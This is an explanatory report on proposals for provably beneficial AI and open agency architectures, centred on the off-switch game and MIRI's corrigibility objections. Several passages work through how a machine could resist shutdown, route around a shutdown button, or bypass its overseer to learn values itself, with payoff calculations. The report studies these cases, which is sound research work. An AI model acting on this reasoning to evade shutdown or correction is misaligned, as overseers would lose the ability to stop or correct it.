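# How early proposals for provably beneficial AI and open agency architectures were received before 2024

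## What was proposed, by whom and when

Provably beneficial AI and open agency architectures are two families of proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began to argue for provably beneficial AI in about 2014. He wanted machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, and David Dalrymple, who writes under the name "davidad", each proposed an open agency architecture, which divides the work of an AI system among separate parts that propose plans, judge them and carry them out.

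Russell and Dalrymple also wanted a mathematical proof that the result would be safe. So did the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who published a related proposal in 2023. Drexler's design depends on its parts checking one another, and he did not ask for a proof. This report includes his design because Dalrymple's plan shares its name and its division of roles.

### What "provably" means

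A proof that a design is safe shows that it meets a precise definition of safe behaviour whenever stated assumptions about the world hold. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the general form of such a theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions ϕ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For an AI system, ϕ includes a world model, which describes how the world responds to actions and lets people predict the results of a plan. The requirements ψ are the specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Formal verification means proving, in steps a machine can check, that the system meets its specification relative to the world model.

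Russell and colleagues pointed out that a verified machine can still do harm if the assumption ϕ is false in the real world or the requirement ψ is the wrong one. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have specified a clean floor. Proof can't reveal this kind of mistake, because nobody has a second formal definition of "desirable" to check the first against.

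Verified software already exists. The same article cites seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. Its developers completed a proof of its correctness in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the kernel's binary code does what its abstract specification describes and nothing more. seL4's website explains that this rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including the buffer overflows that attackers often use to break into computers. But according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The developers also warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

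Russell had similar reservations about his own slogan, "provably beneficial". In *Human Compatible*, which set out his programme for general readers, Russell (2019) called it "an aspiration rather than a promise", and on one undated set of slides he put an asterisk after each word. The book gives an example from computer security. Mathematicians can prove that a protocol for sending passwords is secure, but an attacker may still recover a password by listening to the keyboard, because the proof assumed a purely digital process. A proof about a learning machine could fail in a similar way, since a program that cannot overwrite its own code might learn to persuade people to change it.

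Russell hoped somebody would eventually prove that a machine of a stated design would, with very high probability, behave in a way very close in value (for humans) to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could manage. The result would hold however intelligent the machine's components became. He thought the field was a long way from proving this for really intelligent machines in the real world, and in 2019 he could offer only toy cases. One is a game in which a person makes a couple of paperclips or staples to hint at which she values more, and a robot then makes a large batch for her. Russell called this robot provably beneficial to her, provided that the stated assumptions hold and she plays the game correctly.

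Proponents did not always state their conditions when they used the word "provably". Russell's lecture slides of September 2020 end the story of a coffee-fetching robot with the line "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial", which was plainly shorthand. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, used the word in a stronger sense, to mean that harm is "impossible according to the laws of physics". The same word therefore covered a claim about high probability and a claim about impossibility, and an objection to the second does not necessarily apply to the first.

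### The proposals

Russell began by criticising what he called the standard model of AI, in which people build an optimising machine, give it an objective and leave it to work. The objective may be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, or a reward, a number that the machine receives as it acts and tries to maximise over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell held that people can seldom write such an objective down completely and correctly. His book gives the example of a household robot looking after hungry children. It finds the refrigerator empty and considers the cat as food, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. People can switch off a stupid machine with a faulty objective and try again, but Russell argued that a capable one would resist because being switched off would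 keep it from achieving the objective.

His alternative rests on three principles, which Russell offered as a guide for researchers and developers rather than as laws for machines to follow:

1. A machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of evidence about them is what people do.

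Russell (2017) used the term "human values" in slides for a January conference, but the book refers to preferences. He changed the term because people thought he wanted to install a moral code, his own or somebody else's. He meant something much broader and more personal: whatever would make someone prefer one fully described future life to another, down to the choice of pizza.

The second and third principles draw on a standard way of reasoning under uncertainty. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Russell gives the example of a traveller who accepts a window seat from an airline without looking at the seat map. A robot watching her should lower the probability that she cares much about sitting on the aisle. Russell and his colleagues turned this arrangement into a mathematical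 model called the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them. They derived from the model that the machine has a reason to let the person switch it off.

Drexler questioned a different assumption, that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent with its own goals. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* instead described a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applied this idea to large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. In this model, people supply a goal as a prompt. Generative models, which produce text or images on request, propose many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, and still others carry out the chosen one step by step, within a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors watch the results.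 Drexler stressed that he was describing roles. A very capable system could fill any of them, so the safety of the whole cannot depend on keeping the parts weak.

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture (OAA), posted online in December 2022, centred such an arrangement on a proof. People would build a formal world model with AI's help and specify the outcomes to avoid. An AI would then look for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and nobody would use the policy until it had passed a check against the model and the specification. Dalrymple's post came out about two months before Drexler's document on open agencies, but Drexler's 2019 report is older than either, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

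Deep learning, the technique behind most of the striking advances in AI since about 2011, was also an obstacle for anyone who wanted proofs. Engineers train a large network of simple numerical units on examples until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following, and they are hard to read. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) judged the insides of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification and proposed using neural networks mainly to discover algorithms. An AI would express the algorithm it found as ordinary code and supply a proof that the code meets a specification. Humans would keep control of the specification. The code would carry its proof with it, an idea that George Necula had introduced in the 1990s. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a valid proof.

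The appeal of this scheme is that people need not trust the AI that writes the proof. Checking a proof takes little computation, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. Tegmark and Omohundro called it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They admitted that the AI of 2023 could not yet do everything they required, and that the proof of seL4 had taken its human makers a "gargantuan effort". They expected automated theorem proving to close the gap soon, a forecast on which the proposal depends heavily.

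In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought together most of these lines of work. It defined a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. Ideally this is a proof that the system always meets the specification relative to the world model, but it may instead be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound. Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro were among the seventeen authors, and the paper lists work by each of them and by Dalrymple, but not by Drexler, as central examples of the family.

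### Who reacted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had been studying the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since well before Russell took up the subject. It agreed with him about the problem but later disputed his remedy. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes him at length to explain why a wrongly specified utility function is dangerous.

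Russell was based at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He wrote in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* that the centre aimed "to reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". This meant persuading a wide audience of machine-learning researchers, who build systems by training them on data. Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for the general public as well as for specialists, so the book's reviewers formed another audience. The open agency proposals got most of their early criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers and interested amateurs discuss one another's drafts.

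Funders were sometimes close to the people making the proposals. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes grants for AI safety research. Its 2023 podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* presented the paper he had just co-written. By May 2024 Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research.

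### Timeline

Russell said he publicly committed to the subject in April 2014, when the *Huffington Post* published an article he had written with Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. That November, in *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) asked AI researchers to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of intelligence alone. The phrase evidently needed explaining, because the interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) asked him what it meant.

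| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | In a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, Russell picks superintelligent AI as the likeliest "biggest event in the future of humanity" |
| 19 April 2014 | Russell, Tegmark, Hawking and Wilczek publish their article in the *Huffington Post* |
| 14 November 2014 | Russell calls for AI that is provably aligned with human values |
| 2015 | A conference on the future of AI leads to an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures and to the research agenda by Russell and colleagues |
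| 21 April 2015 | Quanta Magazine publishes its interview with Russell |
| January 2017 | Russell presents an early wording of the three principles |
| 2018 | Tegmark gives a lecture on "intelligible intelligence", to which Tegmark and Omohundro later trace part of their approach |
| 2019 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible*; Drexler publishes *Reframing Superintelligence* |
| 20 December 2022 | Dalrymple posts the Open Agency Architecture |
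| February 2023 | Drexler sets out the open agency model |
| 19 April 2023 | A long explanation of Dalrymple's plan appears on LessWrong |
| 6 September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro publish their proposal for provably safe systems |
| December 2023 | Tegmark presents the proposal in a talk |
| May 2024 | Dalrymple and colleagues publish the guaranteed safe AI framework |

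## Russell's case that an uncertain machine will defer to people

Russell argued that a machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He argued that a machine built on his three principles would not have this reason to resist. When a person reaches for the switch, the machine learns that it was probably about to do something she would dislike, so letting her switch it off serves her better than resisting.

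Russell thought a great deal depended on this argument. *Human Compatible* calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" (quoted in Neth 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). People are in serious trouble if they can't switch a machine off, but if they can, they may also be able to control it in other ways.

The mathematics comes from two 2016 papers by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student at Berkeley, with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. One defines the general assistance game, and the other reduces it to a single decision about an off switch.

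### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody act and infers what reward she is pursuing. The paper identifies two problems with using this technique to give robots the right goals. First, a robot that learns from watching people that they want coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee for itself, which would not help them. Second, the technique assumes that the person behaves as though she were alone. Somebody quickly making herself a cup of coffee teaches the robot poorly, because she has no reason to show it where she keeps the spare coffee or explain what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

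They therefore treated the person and the robot as two players in one game. An assistance game consists of:

- two players, a human H and a robot R, each with a set of possible actions;
- a set of world states, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- a parameter θ that describes H's preferences, which H knows and R does not;
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and pays both players the same amount;
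- a prior, known to both players, over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step the players see the current state, choose their actions and then see each other's choices. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. The robot's objective is always to maximise the reward under the true θ. As it watches H, only its beliefs about θ change. Rohin Shah, a researcher at CHAI who summarised *Human Compatible* in his Alignment Newsletter, described the game as a formal version of Russell's three principles for one person and one robot.

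Russell's example of paperclips and staples shows how the shared reward leads a person to teach the robot her preferences, though no rule requires it. She makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ dollars, with θ equal to 0.49. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. A robot that expects this behavior infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. She ends up with $46.92, according to Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, leaving her with $51.00. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and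 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. A simulated human who moved around the map to show the robot several good areas taught it more than one who went straight to the best spot and stayed there.

They also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a standard problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing everything relevant. Here the unseen part includes θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than a general team problem in which each player has private information. But the reduction assumes that the person and the robot can agree on strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". A follow-up from the same group, *An Efficient, Generalized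 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), cut the computation by another exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

### Why the machine waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced all this to one move by each player. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It doesn't know U, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values. It can do one of three things:

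- **Act** without consulting her. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0 by convention.
- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and waiting. A rational person allows the action if U is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

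E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It beats acting by the average harm the person prevents, and it beats switching off by the average benefit she allows. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, both amounts are above zero and deferring is strictly best.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

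In an example from *Human Compatible*, a robot assistant is considering booking its owner an expensive hotel, and it believes that the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking is worth 10 on average, so the robot would go ahead if it couldn't ask. But there is a 60% chance that she would approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to +90, which makes the robot 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only by 40.5 to 40. The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, but a rational owner can rely on it until the robot is certain.

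Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved a well-known version of it in 1967. Under the theorem, a decision-maker who maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the free evidence.

The argument works only because her decision depends on U. If the robot expected her to press the switch at random half the time, waiting in the numerical example would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A random press would stop the robot without giving it any information about whether its plan was good. In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI and his co-authors had already tried to design a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, by adjusting its utility function. According to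 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that method could at best produce a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Their own robot had a positive reason to leave the switch enabled.

### What the theorem assumes

The derivation is short because the game leaves a lot out. It needs the following assumptions:

- The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility.
- The person can tell whether U is positive or negative, and she always decides accordingly.
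- Waiting costs nothing, and the game ends after her decision.
- Her decision is the robot's only source of further information about U.
- The robot maximises expected utility, revises its beliefs by the standard rules of probability and correctly perceives what she decided.

Even a robot with badly mistaken beliefs about U expects to lose nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person. But if it is certain that U is positive, it also expects to gain nothing, because acting and deferring are then worth the same. Russell's broader claim that the robot benefits the person depends on the robot's initial beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he limited that claim to robots whose priors meet certain conditions on which preferences they allow for and how biased they are.

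Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption about information was an important limitation, because a robot with another way to learn about U might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. They left that possibility and games with more than one round for later work.

Neth questions the assumptions about the robot's reasoning. Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, but such a machine can sometimes prefer not to learn more, because new evidence might mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly by the rules of probability also takes too much computation for many realistic problems. Finally, the robot might mishear the answer. In Neth's version of the hotel example, asking is better than booking by only half a point, so booking becomes the better choice if the chance that the robot confuses "yes" with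 "no" is little more than 1%. This seems to me his most damaging point against the theorem as a practical guarantee, because the incentive to ask is weakest when the robot is most confident.

### When people make mistakes

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person in the numerical example decides wrongly 20% of the time, whatever is at stake. She now allows the good action with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. That is less than the 6 it is worth when she never errs, but still better than acting or switching off. If the robot is certain that U is +10, however, acting is worth 10 and deferring only 8, because she would block the good action one time in five.

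With these payoffs and this error rate, acting becomes a better choice than deferring once the robot is more than about 89% sure that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that U is +10 rather than −20 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

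Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discussed at length when a robot should not defer to a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. They thought it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler cannot judge its driving. They proved that a robot certain of how much its action is worth to a person should defer only if that person is perfectly rational.

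For less extreme cases they assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. The average of π′(U) measures how closely her decisions follow her interests. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or her judgement is better. The more good or harm it expects from the action, the more it expects to lose when she overrules it. The model of human error assumes that she mostly goes wrong when little is at stake, which is more favourable to her than the flat 20% error rate in the example.

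Other researchers extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme. It covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled several kinds of imperfect human reasoning and again found that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

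Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked whether people should want a robot that always defers. A self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In their model, a person gives a series of orders, and the robot can follow each one or do what it thinks she would prefer, based on all her orders so far. They proved that the best robot of this kind does at least as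 well on average as one that always obeys. The best robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. In simulations, a robot that estimated her preferences obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best choice.

This result assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also simulated a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about. It disobeyed more than it should have, and the person could have been better off with a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

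Milli and colleagues therefore recommended giving robots models with too many considerations rather than too few. They also devised a test for missing considerations, based on a simple method of estimating preferences. A robot using this method follows a person's first order whenever any preferences in its model could justify that order. If the robot often disagrees with first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying. In the long run they wanted robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but until then they wanted them to "err on the side of obedience". So by 2017 Russell's own group had published a version of the problem that his critics would press much harder, that a machine may stop deferring while it is still wrong.

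### Why the proposal appealed to academics

Before these papers, the argument over whether a machine would resist shutdown was largely informal. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Others replied that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to protect itself. The off-switch game gave both sides a table of payoffs. Anyone who disagreed with the conclusion could change the assumption they rejected and work out what followed, as the later papers on human error did. Hadfield-Menell described the goal in his talk slides, *The Off Switch*, as designing incentives for artificial agents with "provable guarantees" that people could shut them down.

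The proposal also required a fairly small change to methods AI researchers already used. In the 1980s they had stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and Russell found it puzzling that most of them still assumed it knew its objective. The technical excuse was that a machine that can never learn more about its objective can replace all the possible objectives with their average and behave the same way. This fails when the machine can learn. In the numerical off-switch example, a robot that used only the average would value the action at −2 and switch itself off, missing the 6 it could get by asking.

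Russell included the change in the standard textbook he writes with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In his slides, he contrasts the first three editions, in which people give the machine its objective, with the fourth, in which the objective is a "latent variable" that the machine has to infer. He also applies the idea to image classification. Developers typically train a classifier as though every mistake were equally bad, so it may label a photograph of a person as a gorilla. A classifier that was uncertain how bad different mistakes were could answer "don't know" in risky cases and ask people for guidance. Russell regards this approach as part of AI itself, not as a separate subject called "AI safety".

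Russell also had an answer for researchers who worried that such an uncertain machine would never do anything. When a person asks for coffee, the robot learns that she values coffee more than it had assumed. It can fetch the coffee without knowing how much she values everything else in the house, as long as it leaves those things as they were.

The assistance game resembles the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer tries to get an employee to act in the employer's interest. The assistance game is easier in one respect, because the robot has no interests of its own. According to Shah, Russell hoped that *Human Compatible* would recruit academics from other fields to work out how behaviour reveals preferences and what a machine should do when people's preferences conflict. He also expected commercial pressure to help, because people would pay for an assistant that learned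 what they wanted.

The book persuaded some prominent computer scientists to take its concerns seriously. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review by a researcher who had spent two summers at CHAI, quotes praise from two Turing Award winners, one of whom wrote that the book had "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent AI. A reader could share those concerns without accepting assistance games as the remedy. Shah welcomed Russell's change of model but doubted that it would be enough, partly because powerful AI might come from learning alone and bring problems that the book did not address. He also thought that a model connecting people's behaviour to their preferences would be "extremely hard to get completely right". An uncertain machine might let people correct its mistakes as they came up, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be enough.

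## The objection that deference ends when the machine stops learning

Russell's machine lets a person switch it off because it expects to learn something from her decision. Researchers at MIRI concluded that the machine would resist shutdown, much as one with a fixed objective would, once it had nothing more to learn from her or had found a better way to learn. They thought it might do so while it was badly wrong about what people want.

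### What MIRI wanted from an off switch

MIRI had considered and rejected uncertainty as a remedy before Russell's group published the assistance game. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the goal of an AI that would accept correction even if its programmers had made a mistake in its goals. Such an AI also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair safety measures that break. People can still correct it after it modifies itself, and they can correct any systems it builds.

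To make the problem manageable, they studied an AI with a shutdown button and listed five conditions for its utility function:

1. The AI has a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
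5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues first tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. Too small a reward gives the AI a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, while too large a reward gives it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. Setting the reward so that the AI values shutting down and continuing to run equally removes both incentives in a simple model, but they knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

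They dismissed uncertainty about utility in two paragraphs. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has a reason to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The AI is uncertain about which drug to use, but the programmers' mistake was in the instruction that led it to use drugs.

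Soares and colleagues were also unimpressed by the idea of penalising an AI for deceiving people or blocking the button. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element, and instead wanted a system that had no reason to resist.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, developed the point about uncertainty into a general argument, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI thinks that people have one of three possible utility functions and that they know which. It starts to act on one, and people try to switch it off. The AI infers that it guessed wrong. It could now pursue one of the other two, look for a compromise between them or shut down. Shutting down may well be the best option, because people will then pursue the right one themselves.

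But the AI could also avoid being shut down, learn all it can about people by studying them, and then act on what it has learned. If it is much more capable than they are, it will expect this to go better than leaving the job to them. Once it has finished studying, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself in the meantime.

In the numerical example of the off-switch game, where the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 3.2. If the machine can instead find out the action's value without her, at a loss of 1, it will act only if the value is +10. This plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the machine does better to bypass her. Deferring to a person who never errs would still be worth 6. With this loss, bypassing the person is worth more than deferring once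 she errs more than about 7% of the time.

In this example the person benefits too, getting 5 instead of 3.2. But she is worse off if the machine's research misleads it. Suppose the action is worth −20, but the machine becomes convinced that it is worth +10. The machine acts, and she loses 20 plus the cost of the research. If it had left the decision to her, she would have stopped it four times out of five, for an average loss of 4.

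Designers might try to keep the machine uncertain permanently. Yudkowsky thought this would undermine the original argument, which needs the machine to believe that people's actions reveal what they value. If they do, the machine can learn those values by watching, and if they don't, it has no reason to defer to people. Doubts that no evidence could settle would not help either, because the machine would pursue the average of the possibilities.

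The machine's choice also depends on what it expects to happen after a shutdown. People who switch off a faulty AI will probably repair it and restart it, so a shutdown could lead to much better results than people would get without an AI. This gives the machine another reason to cooperate, but only if it regards the repair as an improvement. A machine that had settled on the wrong values would expect the repaired version to pursue what it considers the wrong goals.

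### Carey's faulty machines

Milli and colleagues had found that a robot with an incomplete model of a person disobeys her too often. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI, asked whether a robot with a faulty model would at least obey an order to shut down. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of the assistance game.

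In his scenarios, a person recommends actions and an AI decides whether to follow her advice. The AI has a formula for her reward but doesn't know one number in it, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than the 1 it assigns to the safe action, so it takes the risky action whatever she advises and whatever it learns about θ.

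The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 to her, she loses on average however she plays. Carey then gave her a shutdown button and tried several ways of making the AI respect it. In all but the first version in the table, Carey assumes that the programmers have hard-coded the AI to obey a shutdown order once it reaches the point where she can give one.

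| Version | What an AI with the sign error does | MIRI condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides for itself whether to obey the order | Ignores the order | Shutting down when told to |
| The AI cannot avoid the button | Shuts down | None of those tested |
| The AI can take a route that avoids the button | Takes that route | Not preventing shutdown; building only agents that obey |
| Shutting down earns the AI a large reward | Shuts down, but so does an AI with the correct formula, which makes it useless | Not seeking shutdown |
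| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | None of those tested |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | Not preventing shutdown; building only agents that obey |

In the second version, the person can get an average result of 0.9 by recommending the safe action first. An AI with the right formula takes it, which is worth 1 to her. A faulty AI takes the risky action anyway, and she shuts it down before it does any harm, for a result of 0. The last two versions differ only in whether the AI gains or loses slightly by avoiding the button. Carey thought a gain was just as realistic as a loss, since an AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

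The earlier theorems about obedience don't cover these cases, because they assume that the AI draws correct conclusions about θ from what it observes. Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which a robot keeps obeying if its model predicts a person's early orders badly. Carey also described an error that this safeguard could miss. Suppose a person always chooses the better of two actions, but the AI's model treats the two as a single action. The AI predicts her choices perfectly, passes the check and then carries out the worse action every time, so it never shuts down when that is the better action.

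A sign error is a severe bug, and any design can fail if somebody programs it wrongly. Carey answered that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed. For uncertainty to give the same protection, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Reasoning exactly about every possible world and set of values takes far too much computation, so programmers would have to use shortcuts, and a serious mistake in one could disable the protection.

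Carey therefore wanted the shutdown mechanism to depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposed a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the AI's actions, with code simple enough to verify rigorously. The rest of the AI should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the AI's prior or reward function is wrong. MIRI announced his work in *New paper* as a response to *The Off-Switch Game*, and likewise concluded that an AI which learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence.

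Verifying the module would show only that its code was correct. The AI's incentive to leave the module alone depends on everything outside it, and the table shows how easily a small gain can upset that incentive. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system in the CIRL framework that met all his requirements, but he did not describe one.

### Longer games, human error and the cost of asking

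Carey's machines fail because of a programming error. Contributors to LessWrong later considered machines without such errors and dropped three other assumptions of the off-switch game, one at a time. These were that the game has a single round, that the person is rational, and that asking the person has no drawback.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. The person loses 1 each time the robot takes the first action and gains 1 each time it takes the second, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes the first action, and she tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to skip its turn, stay on and ask about the second action, which could be worth 99 to her.

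A small change to the rules, letting the person also answer "wait", makes the robot obedient again. She can say "wait" when she dislikes one proposal but expects a better one later. The robot can then infer from an order to shut down that nothing it could propose would be worth having, so it has no reason to stay on.

This repair requires the robot's owner to judge everything the robot might do in the remaining rounds. People are worse at judging a long plan than a single step, and a robot that accounts for this will sometimes have reason to overrule them. Its owner would seldom make a mistake if it asked about one small step at a time, but the number of questions would then grow with the length of the job, and few people would want a household robot that asked permission so often.

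If asking a question causes some loss, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. In the numerical example, a robot that is 60% sure its action is good should accept a loss of up to 6 to consult somebody who never errs, while a robot that is 95% sure should accept a loss of no more than 1.

These failures are much less alarming than the ones Carey describes. A robot that stays on to ask another question has disobeyed an order, but it has also dropped the plan that the person rejected. An owner might even prefer a robot that asks only when it is in real doubt. But this is safe only if the robot is in doubt at the right times, and a robot with one of the errors Carey describes would not be.

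### The exchange of October 2022

Scott Alexander (2022) tried to explain MIRI's objection for his blog readers in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell and Yudkowsky then took up the dispute themselves, and Alexander published Russell's comments and Yudkowsky's answers.

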